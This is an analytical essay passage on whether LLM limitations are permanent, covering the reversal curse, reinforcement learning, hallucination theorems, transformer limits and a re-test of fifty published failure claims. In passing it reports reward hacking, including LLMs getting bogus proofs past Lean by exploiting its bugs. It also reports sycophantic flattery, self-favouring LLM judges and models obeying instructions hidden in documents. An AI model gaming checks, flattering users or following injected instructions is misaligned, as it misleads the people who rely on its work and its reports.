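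The employee should fine-tune a third model on 400 ordinary conversations, in case any training on the agency's messages reduces guessing. She can also swap the roles, training on dates and testing on buildings. She can use the same test sets to evaluate a new prompt.

Nobody outside the developer knows what a commercial model has already been trained on, so a researcher who trains it further can only be sure that her test problems were held out from her own training. Bhatia (2026), in *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI’s Abilities*, avoids this problem by training a tiny language model from scratch on written-out solutions to the 15 puzzle, in which a player slides numbered tiles into order. The model has a vocabulary of only 17 symbols, and Bhatia knows everything in its training data.

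Even model B's result would be limited evidence against Sotala, because it shows only that training on one kind of unclear message helped with others. The "before" column is more relevant to his argument. If a new model guessed at only 3% of each kind of unclear message, and its developer had never trained it on anything like them, its general training would have carried over to them in the way he doubts.

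### The reversal curse

Researchers have tested fixes of this sort most thoroughly on the reversal curse. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) invented celebrities, so that facts about them could not be in any model's earlier training data. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on sentences such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". In one set of 30 facts the name always came first, and in another set of 30 the description always came first. Each fact appeared in 30 paraphrases. They then asked the model about the facts in both directions.

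| Order in training | Accuracy, same direction | Accuracy, reverse direction |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

The lower figure of 50% is partly because a description is harder to reproduce word for word than a name. In the reverse direction, the model had not learned even a faint association. Given the description, it assigned the correct name no higher probability than a random one. Yet when the fact is in the prompt, a model such as GPT-4 reverses it easily. The failure therefore lies in what the model learns from training text, not in an inability to follow the logic.

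Berglund and colleagues tried several ways to remove the failure, and none helped. They changed the training settings, the model's size and the model family, added paraphrases, rewrote the facts as questions and answers, and enlarged the dataset from 3,000 examples to 40,000. They also included other facts in both orders, so that the model could learn that such sentences are reversible.

They looked for the same effect in facts about real people. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but when they gave it the parents it had named and asked for the child, it succeeded for only 33% of them, even with ten tries per question. This is weaker evidence, as they acknowledge, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how often each order appeared in the training data. *Challenging AI Paper Claims with Practical Replication* makes the broader objection that the paper's experiment was badly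 set up. A flaw in that set-up is unlikely to fully explain the failure, because Allen-Zhu and Li found the same failure at about the same time in models they had trained from scratch.

The fixes that work change what the model has to predict during training. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports that changing Llama's training objective improved its performance on one reversal task by about 70 percentage points. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) used every training text twice, once forwards and once with its words in reverse order but names kept intact. They argue that more data alone will not solve the problem, because most facts are rare and many will only appear in one order.

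It is less clear whether such fixes teach the general rule. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) in effect ran a held-out-family test. In their simplest dataset, a model trained from scratch saw 39,800 short sequences, nearly all of them facts given in both directions, and 200 facts given only forwards. After ordinary next-word training, it reversed almost none of the 200, so practice on the other facts had not taught it to reverse new ones.

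Two other training methods did far better. One hides words anywhere in a sentence and has the model fill them in using the words on both sides, as BERT does. The other shows an ordinary LLM a sentence with a gap, followed by the complete sentence. The first method reached 100% on the simplest dataset and 86.4% on invented celebrities, while the second reached 99.5% and 45.0%. But when the researchers never hid the first name in a fact, so that the model never had to work it out from the rest, accuracy fell to 0%. The methods succeed by giving the model practice at the reverse direction of every fact. Inside the trained models, a fact and its reverse also appear to be stored separately. Coda-Forno and colleagues found no simple operation that turns one into the other, though they tested only linear operations. I think these methods fix the behaviour generally, but do so by having the model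 learn each fact in both directions.

Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, come closer to teaching a rule. They add sentences that carry no information, such as "The name of Alice is Alice", to facts such as "Alice's husband is Bob". For a one-layer transformer, they compare the score of the right reverse answer with that of each wrong one:

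margin = score(right name) − score(wrong name)

After training on forward facts alone, the margin between the right name and the other candidates is exactly zero, so the model does no better than chance. Adding the extra sentences makes the margin positive. The proof assumes that "wife" is the exact opposite of "husband" in the model's internal representation, which is at best roughly true of real models. Even so, a pretrained model with a billion parameters went from near zero to 50% accuracy on real-world reversals, none of which appeared in its training.

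In current products the symptom is much milder. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) reports that GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of facts when asked directly and 74% when asked in reverse, and that reasoning narrows such gaps. In multiple-choice form, reverse questions were no harder than direct ones for any of the 13 models tested. The paper concludes that models have the two-way association and fail to recall it, but the multiple-choice result doesn't quite show this, because a model given "Tom Cruise" as an option can check it using the forward fact about his mother. Reasoning may help by proposing candidates and checking each one in the same way.

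So the reversal curse is fading for well-known facts, but the underlying weakness of ordinary next-word training persisted in the 2026 experiments. Developers whose applications depend on obscure facts can avoid the reversal curse by putting the relevant document in the prompt. In the slides *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu likewise recommends retrieval, or adding reversed facts to the pretraining data.

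### Does reinforcement learning create abilities?

Most recent gains in reasoning come from reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. The model attempts a problem, a program checks the final answer, and training makes successful attempts more likely. Researchers disagree about whether this training gives a model new abilities or makes it use old ones more reliably.

The dispute turns on a measure called pass@k, the chance that at least one of k tries is right. For a question that the model solves with probability p on each try,

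pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) compares models before and after reinforcement learning on several mathematics benchmarks. The trained models solve more problems with only a few tries per problem, but the base models catch up and then overtake them with tens or hundreds of tries.

Two invented questions show how that can happen. The base model solves the first on 10% of tries and the second on 2%. Training raises the first to 80% but lowers the second to zero. On a single try, average accuracy rises from 6% to 40%. If a question counts as solved when at least one of 200 tries succeeds, the base model averages 99% and the trained model 50%. Training has made the model far more useful but narrowed the range of problems it can solve.

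A base model with hundreds of tries may also reach some right answers by bad reasoning. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) counts a try as a success only if both the answer and the reasoning are correct, and finds that the trained models do better than the base models for every number of tries k. This is a serious objection to the first result, at least for mathematics problems with short answers, but it depends on how well the reasoning can be graded.

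*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that training builds new skills by making the parts of a problem more reliable. If a solution needs ten steps and the model gets each right half the time, it succeeds about once in 1,000 tries. At 95% per step, it succeeds 60% of the time. A researcher who sampled the base model 100 times would probably see no solution and conclude that training created the ability, while one who sampled it 5,000 times would almost certainly see a solution and conclude that the ability was already there. Part of the disagreement is therefore about how rarely a model can succeed and still count as having an ability.

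The most recent evidence mostly suggests that base models already have much of the ability. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (October 2026) describes earlier findings that base models can already backtrack and check their work, and that training mainly teaches them when to do so. In one case, just starting the answer with a cue such as "Alright" gave a Qwen3 model much of the gain from training. The paper still treats the question as open.

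Reinforcement learning that rewards only correct solutions has nothing to reinforce if the model never produces one. Before paying for this training, a builder can sample the model a few hundred times on the failing task. If some attempts succeed, training will probably make success more common. If none do, it may be better to train on the separate steps first.

### How far the gains travel

All of that concerns improvement on the kind of task the model practised. Sotala's question is about other kinds of task, where controlled evidence is scarce because developers train models on many things at once and don't publish the list.

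The case that training transfers only narrowly was strongest around the start of 2026. 80,000 Hours' *what the hell happened with agi timelines* describes how models trained to reason became much better at mathematics, logic and coding but still could not book a flight or organise an event. A senior employee of an AI company told the programme that they had come to expect AGI later because this basically ruled out rapid generalisation from checkable tasks to uncheckable ones. Beren Millidge, quoted in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025), says that companies spend billions of dollars on experts who write questions and example reasoning for the skills that benchmarks measure. If so, higher scores on ten benchmarks may come from training data paid for separately for each one rather than from a general improvement.

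Later in the year the mood changed. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* lists models that complete a day's worth of software engineering, breakthroughs in mathematics, and Anthropic's statement that Claude writes 80% of its code. These gains are large, but most are in areas where a program can check the work, so they provide little evidence about transfer to other areas.

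Tasks that look unlike the training problems give better evidence of transfer. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved nearly as many of Corrêa and colleagues' planning tasks when the names in them were random as when they were meaningful. METR's rating of models at designing AI evaluations, a task no program can score, also rose within a year. Neither result shows that transfer was the cause, because the planning domains were public and a developer could have trained on evaluation design directly.

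Creative writing is an even harder case. Sotala saw no clear difference when he switched on Claude's reasoning for fiction. A commenter replied that DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, led a creative-writing ranking, but the judge was another LLM. A second commenter found R1 very hard to steer in a long collaboration. The evidence so far suggests that gains from reinforcement learning carry over well to new problems with a similar structure, but much less predictably to work that depends on taste or on noticing what someone left unsaid.

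### Kruer's argument and the 2026 proofs

In September 2026, Kruer argued that the limit is structural. He says models generalise well only to tasks very close to those they trained on. On other tasks, a model will often game the measure of success, a behaviour researchers call reward hacking. He says the only solution is for someone who knows the field to write a rigorous specification of success.

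Such people are rare and expensive, because writing specifications is a separate skill that many good software engineers lack. The specification can also cost more than the work. Kruer reports that a typical processor project has about three specification and validation engineers for every design engineer. People could review the output instead, but they are slow and miss things, so the speed of review would limit how much work got done, however many AI workers there were.

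The mathematical results of 2026 are the obvious challenge. An OpenAI model proved that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can blow up in finite time when a smooth external force acts on the fluid. Kelly and colleagues cite OpenAI's formally verified work on this problem and a version of the generalised Riemann hypothesis in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof.

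These results refute the strongest version of the sceptical view. *A Bear Case*, an essay that Sotala relies on, describes LLM competence as separate points and their immediate neighbourhoods, meaning problems whose solutions are in the training data. Nobody had solved the problems in these results before, so their solutions could not have been in the training data.

Kruer's own version is harder to refute because he never says how large a neighbourhood is. How far the Navier–Stokes proof was from the model's training data is also in dispute. anaguma (2024) relays the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster's account in *anaguma's Shortform*, a running thread that began that year. Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge had worked on the problem for a year with the help of Claude and OpenAI's Codex, and had already released computer-checked proofs of related results. Buckmaster was concerned that OpenAI might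 have trained on their Codex sessions. If it had, the step from the training data to the proof would have been shorter, though still one that no one had published.

Other evidence counts against Kruer's claim that even small changes to a familiar task lead to outright failure. The best models passed most of the question families in Humanity's First Exam, including their variants. His claim better fits weaker models and questions about pictures.

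Kruer would expect proofs like these, because they fall under his best case for specification, where mathematicians have spent decades examining the statement to be proved. Even there, he notes, LLMs have got bogus proofs past Lean by exploiting its bugs. The proofs show how far models can go with a finished specification but not how they do without one, so they neither support nor weaken his claim that most work will stay out of reach.

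The letting agency case shows why that claim is plausible. The employee's first criteria passed any guess that turned out to be right. If she had trained the model with those criteria as the reward, she would have taught it to guess.

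## Judging arguments that a failure is permanent

Sotala and Kruer argue mostly from examples, so a better model can always weaken their case. A proof looks safer, because no future model can overturn a theorem. Several researchers have proved that LLMs must hallucinate, or state plausible falsehoods. Suzuki, He and colleagues note in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) that journalists have cited such proofs to argue that hallucinations can't be stopped.

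A correct theorem can still be irrelevant to a builder. An eight-digit calculator fails on infinitely many multiplications, and shopkeepers use it anyway. Four questions help to tell whether a theorem about LLMs matters for a particular application:

- What exactly does the theorem bound?
- Does it guarantee failure on one input, on infinitely many, or at some rate on the inputs people really send?
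- Which of its assumptions fail once the model may write out its reasoning, use tools or decline to answer?
- Does the result also apply to people and to every other computer?

If a limit applies to everything that could do the job, it is no reason to prefer a person or a conventional program to an LLM.

### The proof that hallucination is inevitable

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, treat an LLM as a program that returns an answer to every input, and the truth as a function that fixes one correct answer to every input. A model hallucinates if it ever disagrees with that function. Their proof uses diagonalisation, the method by which Georg Cantor showed that some infinite sets are larger than others. They list the models down the side of a table and all possible questions along the top. They then define the truth so that it contradicts model 0 on question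 0, model 1 on question 1, and so on down the diagonal. Here is an invented example with three models:

| | Question 0 | Question 1 | Question 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 0 | **yes** | no | no |
| Model 1 | yes | **yes** | no |
| Model 2 | no | no | **no** |
| "Truth" | no | no | yes |

Every model in the list makes at least one mistake. More training doesn't help, because Xu and colleagues list each stage of each model's training separately. To get infinitely many mistakes, they allow free-text answers and define the correct answer to question i to differ from the answers of models 0 to i. Model 5 is then wrong on question 5 and every later one. A single model is a list of length one, so the result covers every model that a computer can run.

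Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, use the same argument to claim that scale cannot remove hallucination. Their proof of the infinite version contains a slip. They choose which model to contradict on question k by taking the remainder when k is divided by k + 1. That remainder is always k, so the proof contradicts each model only once. Xu and colleagues' construction doesn't have this problem.

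The theorem shows that every model fails to match some "truth" that the proof builds out of the models' own answers. But if a computer can calculate a truth, the program that calculates it never gets it wrong. The constructed truth has no connection to the facts of chemistry or tenancy law, so the theorem gives no error rate for questions about them. Xu and colleagues apply the theorem to real LLMs by reasoning that their formal world is part of the real one, but this shows only that each model fails at some conceivable task.

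Mohsin and colleagues also apply their argument to a real task, the halting problem, which asks whether a given program will eventually stop or run for ever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can answer this correctly in every case. If an LLM were wrong about only finitely many programs, someone could add a table of the right answers for those and obtain a program that solves the halting problem, which is impossible. The LLM must therefore be wrong about infinitely many programs, as must any other software that always answers yes or no.

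Even infinitely many failures can be too rare to matter. Suppose a model receives question 0 half the time, question 1 a quarter of the time, question 2 an eighth of the time and so on, and gets every question from number 20 onwards wrong. It fails on infinitely many questions but on only about one request in a million. Suzuki and colleagues prove more generally that, with enough good training data, a suitable training method and some knowledge of how long inputs tend to be, the probability of hallucination can be made arbitrarily small, even though the set of failing inputs stays infinite. They conclude that when hallucination is a practical problem, it comes from the data or the algorithm. However, their proof assumes nothing about the structure of language, so it gives no reason to think that the necessary amount of data is practical to collect.

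Whether hallucination is inevitable also depends on whether a model can decline to answer. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues note in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that a question-and-answer database with a calculator never hallucinates if it replies "I don't know" to everything else. Xu and colleagues agree that a model that never answers never hallucinates, but add that once it answers any question outside its training data, some possible truth makes it wrong. *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability* (2026) addresses the more useful question of how many inputs a system can answer while guaranteeing that it never gives a false answer. Xu and colleagues also accept that their main theorem doesn't apply to models with access to outside knowledge, because such models learn about the truth from more than training examples.

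Two related limits, on computing time and memory, are more concrete. Xu and colleagues illustrate the first with the task of listing every string of n letters from a two-letter alphabet. For n = 40 there are about 1.1 trillion strings, so no person or computer will finish quickly. Mohsin and colleagues discuss the memory limit. A model stored in c bits can take at most 2^c forms, while m yes-or-no questions have 2^m possible sets of answers, so if m is larger than c, the model cannot store some of those sets. A database has the same limit, but its owner can add to it without retraining anything.

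### Rare facts and the reward for guessing

Statistical theorems can be more informative, because they bound a rate. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), Kalai and Vempala observe that most language models give every string some probability and so are certain to produce a falsehood occasionally. They therefore set out to estimate how often this happens. Kalai and colleagues extended the result in 2025 and published a revised version in *Nature* as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026).

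Kalai and colleagues compare writing a true statement with the easier job of recognising one. In their test, half the statements are true and half are random plausible errors. A language model can take the test by accepting every statement whose probability it puts above a threshold. They prove that the model's rate of false statements when it writes is at least about twice its error rate on the test. For example, a model that can only guess which of 365 dates is someone's birthday does hardly better than chance on the test, and nearly every birthday it writes is wrong.

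To estimate how many facts are of this kind, they use a method due to Turing. Suppose a sample of ten names contains Ann four times, Bob three times, and Cy, Di and Ed once each. Three of the ten entries are names that occur once, so the chance that the next name will be new is roughly 30%. Similarly, the share of facts that appear once in the training data indicates how many other facts do not appear at all. For facts with no pattern, such as birthdays, the theorem states that with at least 99% probability

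error rate ≥ s − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here N is the number of training examples, s is the share of them whose question is answered exactly once in the data, and m is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. It compares how often the model gives answers to which it assigns a fairly high probability with how often those answers occur in the training distribution.

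Suppose 20% of 100 million birthday examples are about people who appear only once. A birthday has 364 wrong answers, so the second term is 0.5%, and the third is about 1.5%. A perfectly calibrated model therefore gets at least about 18% of birthdays wrong, even if its training data contains no errors. With only 10,000 examples, the third term is 90%, so the bound falls below zero and no longer implies any minimum error rate.

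The argument that this failure is permanent depends on δ staying small. Pretraining keeps δ small, because a model with a large δ could lower its prediction error by rescaling its probabilities, but post-training does not. If the model learns to answer "I don't know" about everyone whose birthday it has not seen, it gives that reply far more often than the training text does, δ rises to about 20%, and the bound disappears. Adding more examples of "I don't know" to the pretraining data is not enough, because the theorem already allows for them. A model can match how often people say "I don't know" in the text without giving that reply for the birthdays it has not seen.

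The theorem also doesn't explain why models have often hallucinated references to books and articles (less often in recent years). Real books and articles are usually mentioned in several places, so few should count as rare facts. Kalai and colleagues suggest that neural networks are worse than databases at storing titles.

If post-training can fix the problem, something else must explain why developers have not finished fixing it. Kalai and colleagues blame the way benchmarks score answers. When a correct answer earns one point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn zero, a model should always guess. If a wrong answer costs L points, a model that is right with probability p should answer only when

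p > L / (1 + L)

A penalty of 1 point for a wrong answer makes guessing worthwhile only above 50% confidence, and a penalty of 9 points only above 90%. Of ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues reviewed, only one gave any credit for admitting uncertainty.

They showed the effect with 4,326 factual questions and a simple safeguard, in which the model answers twice and abstains if its answers disagree. For GPT-5, the safeguard cut wrong answers from about 44% to 14% and right answers from 49% to 42%. Because accuracy fell, a developer who cared only about accuracy would have rejected the safeguard. But with a penalty of 1 for each error, GPT-5's score rose from 0.05 to 0.28. When the researchers stated the scoring rule in the prompt, the safeguard helped, or at least did not harm, all four models they tested at every penalty. Without the safeguard, every model would have scored higher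 at penalties of 3 or 9 by never answering.

Abstaining to avoid errors can also mean withholding correct answers. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) simulates a well-calibrated model that is wrong 25% of the time. To get errors down to 5%, it has to withhold 52% of its correct answers. Calibration alone doesn't prevent this. A model that is 75% confident about every answer, and right 75% of the time, is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. How well models can learn to make that distinction is an empirical question that none of these theorems settles.

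The letting agency can avoid the issue for most of its facts by having the assistant look them up. The rent of a particular flat is the kind of detail that appears at most once in the training data, and no person could work it out from general knowledge. If the lookup returns nothing, the assistant should say so. The reward for guessing remains when search finds no clear answer, so the employee still has to test that case.

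### Missing context and matters of taste

Sometimes even a model that knows everything in its training data lacks what it needs. Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, defines a ceiling on how much of the uncertainty about the right output the input can resolve:

R* = I(X; Y) / H(Y)

H(Y) is the uncertainty about the right output Y before anyone reads the input X, measured in bits. I(X; Y) is the number of bits by which reading the input reduces it. Whatever a model does with an input, it cannot add information about the answer that was not there, so no model can exceed R*. Majumdar divides the shortfall into two parts:

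1 − R* = δ_r + δ_u

More context can remove the resolvable part, δ_r, but the subjective part, δ_u, remains because the right answer depends on taste or something else with no fixed value.

Suppose the agency's assistant has 16 equally likely replies, which is 4 bits of uncertainty. A tenant's message narrows them to four, which removes 2 of the 4 bits, so R* is 50%. If the assistant asks which building the tenant means, the answer narrows the replies to two and removes another bit, so δ_r is 25%. The last two replies differ only in tone, and the remaining bit makes δ_u 25%.

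Despite its name, the reliability ceiling is not a maximum success rate. In this example, a model that picks one of the four replies at random is right 25% of the time, not 50%. If "yes" is the right answer to 90% of messages and the messages give no clue about which ones, R* is zero, but a model that always answers yes is right 90% of the time. If either tone would please the tenant, the subjective part does the agency no harm. Majumdar allows for this by treating as equivalent any outputs that do the same job, such as two programs that pass the same tests.

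On this measure, arithmetic and formal proofs have a ceiling of 100%, so the theorem sets no limit on them. Factual questions and vaguely specified programs can reach 100% with the right context, but creative writing cannot. Majumdar finds some support in benchmark scores, since the best models have levelled off near the maximum on mathematics tests but well below it on most writing tests. This is weak evidence for the theory, because writing scores could also level off if graders disagree or models have stopped improving.

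The theorem applies equally to people, so it helps us decide which failures to attribute to the model. If a message fits two buildings equally well, nobody can guess the right one more than half the time, and every new model that guesses will still make these errors. But an experienced letting agent would ask which building was meant, and the theorem doesn't prevent a model from learning to do the same.

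### What a transformer can compute in one pass

The best argument for a limit specific to LLMs is that a transformer has a fixed number of layers. Each layer processes all the tokens at once, so a single pass has the same number of consecutive steps whether the input has ten tokens or ten thousand. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal showed in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2023) that, with realistic limits on numerical precision, a single pass can compute no more than a constant-depth threshold circuit can. Such a circuit has a fixed number of layers of simple gates, each of which checks whether enough of its inputs are on.

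Under a standard conjecture in complexity theory, this rules out keeping track of five cups through a long list of swaps. A parallel method combines neighbouring swaps in pairs, then combines the pairs, and so on, which takes ten rounds for 1,024 swaps and eleven for 2,048. The number of rounds grows with the list, but a model's number of layers is fixed, so any given model eventually runs out of layers.

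That point may be a long way off. If each round took four layers, a 40-layer model could in principle handle 1,024 swaps in one pass. The theorem bounds what happens as inputs grow without limit, so it doesn't give the length at which a particular model fails, or how often users send inputs that long.

Written reasoning removes the assumption of a single pass, because each token the model writes becomes input for the next pass. A model can write down the order of the cups after every swap, so it only has to work out one swap at a time. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), Merrill and Sabharwal worked out how much this helps. If the number of written steps grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, written reasoning adds little. If the number grows in proportion to the length, the model can track the cups or do any other recognition task that needs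 only a fixed amount of memory. If it can grow as any polynomial of the length, the version of the transformer they studied can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time.

This is a fundamental limit in the strict sense, since it follows from the architecture and larger models of the same depth have it too. It doesn't apply to a person with a pencil or to a short program with a loop. The limit is on a single pass, so it matters most to builders who turn reasoning off to save money or time.

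Positive theoretical results show that some setting of a model's parameters would solve a problem, but not that training will find that setting. They therefore don't establish that a trained model has the ability. For example, a constant-depth threshold circuit can count identical items, but the models that Dai and Fan tested failed to do so once the strings were long enough.

### Predictions from the training objective

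McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, argue that the best way to predict an LLM's failures is to consider the task it was trained to do, predicting the next word of internet text. They expected models to do better on common tasks than on equally hard rare ones, and better when the correct answer is likely text. They expected likely input text to help too, but less. They tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eleven tasks and found all three effects.

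| Task for GPT-4 | Accuracy, common or likely case | Accuracy, rare or unlikely case |
|---|---|---|
| Decode a simple cipher (likely or unlikely answer) | 51% | 13% |
| Reverse a list of words (likely or unlikely answer) | 97% | 53% |
| Translate into Pig Latin (common or rare variant) | 42% | 23% |
| Encode a sentence in a cipher (likely or unlikely input) | 21% | 11% |

In one example, GPT-4 correctly decoded a sentence in which every letter had moved 13 places, a cipher often used online. When the letters of the same sentence moved 12 places instead, GPT-4 produced "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet," although the original sentence was about something not being planned from the beginning.

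The predictions are impressive because the researchers derived them from the training objective, and they apply to tasks in which probability should make no difference. But they give only the direction of an effect, not a minimum size. To see why the effect could shrink, we can treat decoding as weighing how likely a sentence is in ordinary text against how well it fits the cipher. Suppose a familiar sentence is 1,000 times as likely as the correct one in ordinary text. If the model's reading of the cipher favours the correct sentence by only 100 to 1, the familiar one is still 10 times as likely overall. If its reading favours the correct sentence by a million to 1, the correct one is 1,000 times as likely. The preference for familiar text is the same in both cases, but it causes errors only when the model is bad at reading the cipher.

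McCoy and colleagues also chose tasks on which they expected models to struggle, and left the effects of post-training for later work, assuming that pretraining matters more because it lasts much longer. Reinforcement learning for reasoning has since become a much larger part of training. In the planning tests by Corrêa and colleagues, random names also made the text far less familiar, but they hardly lowered the performance of the newest model tested. This shows that unfamiliar text need not remain a serious obstacle, though it doesn't show that the cipher effect has faded, because the task was different.

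A model that can run code can decode any shift cipher exactly. The theory is most useful for designing perturbation tests. A builder whose application handles unusual addresses or rare surnames should test those separately, because an average score on typical inputs would not show failures on rare ones.

### The cost of lowering the prediction error

*The wall confronting large language models* (Coveney and Succi, 2025) argues that raising LLMs to the reliability science demands is intractable because of the resources it would take. Pretraining error, which researchers call loss, falls roughly as N^(−α), where N is the amount of parameters, data or computation. Coveney and Succi take α to be about 0.1, a figure they consider generous. Cutting the loss by a factor of r then takes r^(1/α) times the resources, so halving it takes 2^10, or 1,024, times as much. With their figure of 0.05 for computation,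 halving the loss takes about a million times as much. The random-sampling methods common in physics have an exponent of 0.5, so they need four times the resources to halve their error.

The main objection is that the loss cannot fall to zero, because text is partly unpredictable. Writers often choose between equally good words, and no model can reliably predict which one they picked. Suppose the loss is 2.0, of which 1.5 is this floor, and the part above the floor shrinks with an exponent of 1/3. Eight times the resources would halve that part from 0.5 to 0.25, but the total would fall only from 2.0 to 1.75. Anyone who ignored the floor would calculate an exponent of about 0.06, which would be low mostly because of the text's unpredictability.

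Succi, Coveney and Hansen (2026) reply in *On the Smallness of the Large Language Models Scaling Exponents* that the floor doesn't change their conclusion, because at the size of modern LLMs it makes up so much of the loss that the total barely falls, whatever the exponent of the rest. This is true but doesn't answer the objection, because a model that reached the floor would be predicting as well as possible. The important quantity is the resources needed to reduce the loss above the floor. Halving that loss three times takes 512 times the resources with an exponent of 1/3, which is still a lot but far less than the roughly billion times needed with an exponent of 0.1.

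The inference from loss to reliability is even weaker. Coveney and Succi themselves warn that loss is only a "pseudo-metric", because lowering it can make a model's results worse. Schaeffer and colleagues also showed that a small gain per token can produce a large gain on whole answers. The exponents describe only pretraining, but the jump in planning ability between GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 probably owed much to training for reasoning, and the mathematical proofs of 2026 are reliable because a program checked them, not because of a low loss.

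The argument does count against a plan that relies on pretraining scale alone. If a failure shrinks only when developers train much larger models on more text, each further improvement will cost many times more than the last.

### What each argument means for a builder

| Argument | What it rules out | What it leaves open | What a builder should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagonal proof (Xu and colleagues; Mohsin and colleagues) | One model that is right under every possible truth | The error rate on real questions | Ignore it when choosing a model, and measure errors on real inputs |
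| Undecidable and very slow problems | A method that always gives a correct answer in reasonable time | Most everyday cases, and partial answers | Limit the size of the problem, and accept "cannot tell" as a result |
| Rare facts (Kalai and colleagues) | A calibrated pretrained model that never invents patternless facts | Models that abstain or look things up | Retrieve such facts, and penalise wrong answers in tests |
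| Reliability ceiling (Majumdar) | Recovering information that the input does not contain | Asking, searching, and accepting several good answers | Supply the context or have the model ask, and leave matters of taste to the user |
| One-pass limit (Merrill and Sabharwal) | Some step-by-step tasks on very long inputs without written reasoning | The length at which a given model fails, and what training will find | Turn on reasoning or use code, and test at the longest realistic length |
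| Training objective (McCoy and colleagues) | Nothing with certainty | How large the effect is in current models | Test rare inputs and unlikely answers separately |
| Scaling exponents (Coveney and Succi) | Cheap, large cuts in loss through pretraining scale alone | Gains from post-training, inference compute and the scaffold | Find out which lever reduces the failure before waiting for a larger model |

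## How earlier claims about LLM limits have fared

Theorems settle few of the failures that builders meet, so it helps to know how often earlier reports of failure have stayed true. Many of the reports published since ChatGPT appeared are now old enough to check. Queen and Zou's study, the source of the earlier verdicts on letter counting and the reversal curse, checks 50 of them.

### Fifty findings, run again

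Queen and Zou chose widely cited claims about LLMs and repeated each one's set-up on 20 models from eight developers. They compare the strength of each effect with what the original paper reported:

e = effect in the newer model / effect in the original paper

This relative effect size, e, is 1 if the effect is as strong as it was originally, 0 if it has gone, and negative if it has reversed. For each claim, they fit a trend line to e across the models' release dates and read off its value at 30 September 2026. If that value is 0.2 or less, the claim counts as expired. Otherwise it counts as weakened, persisted or strengthened, depending on the value.

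| Verdict | Claims | What they are about |
|---|---|---|
| Expired | 22 (44%) | Mostly abilities: counting letters, arithmetic in unusual bases, finding a fact in the middle of a long text, citing real works, keeping to a right answer when challenged |
| Weakened | 17 (34%) | The reversal curse, questions that join two facts, instructions spread over several messages, invented software packages, social biases, obeying instructions hidden in a document |
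| Persisted | 8 (16%) | Mostly preferences and judgement |
| Strengthened | 3 (6%) | Judges favouring their own answers, praise that follows the user's preference, uneven "random" numbers |

The claim that LLMs often fabricate citations no longer holds for some recent models. In 2023, Walters and Wilder asked ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, for short literature reviews, searched for every work it cited, and found that 55% of the citations were fake. Queen and Zou sent the same prompts to GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, which rarely made anything up, though some other recent models still do. preLights' *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) discusses large-scale evidence of non-existent citations. That evidence is compatible with the improvement, because many people write with older or weaker models, and fake references stay in print after the models that produced them are retired.

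*ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше*, Губайловский's Russian account of the study, reports that about 60% of the effects were still noticeable two years after publication. A typical finding has therefore lasted more than two years, although it has usually become weaker in that time. The account also gives an average life of about 16 months, but this covers only expired claims, since the others have no measured lifetime yet. The shortest-lived finding, that models reason for too long about simple sums, lasted six weeks.

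### Why preferences outlast errors

The kind of failure a claim describes is a better guide to whether it will last than the claim's subject. Five of the nine claims about reasoning expired, as did six of the 11 about sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and deception. If models get something wrong and the right answer is easy to check, developers can train on that answer, but if models lean towards something, there may be no right answer to train on.

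Training can even cause a model's tendency to flatter users. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model praised almost any idea its users had. The company admitted that it had relied too much on users' immediate likes and dislikes. A more capable model trained on that feedback might flatter people more skilfully.

The claim that LLM judges prefer their own answers has strengthened, but it needs qualifying. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves* (2025) tested models as judges of answers to questions with checkable solutions. Stronger models favoured their own answers more, mostly because those answers were better. But when their own answers were wrong, stronger models were also more likely to prefer them anyway. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) points out that a judge that could not solve a question may also be unsure how to grade it, and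 so may sometimes choose its own wrong answer by chance. A builder who uses an LLM as a judge has good reason to expect this problem to last, but not to assume that all of it is bias.

### What a verdict can hide

One trend line covers both small and large models. Suppose a failure has vanished from the large models released this autumn, but the small ones still show it at 36% of its original strength. If there are equal numbers of each, the line passes through 18% of the original strength and the claim counts as expired. But if the original failure rate was 50%, a builder who runs a small model to save money will still see it fail 18% of the time. Queen and Zou acknowledge that an expired effect can remain strong in individual models.

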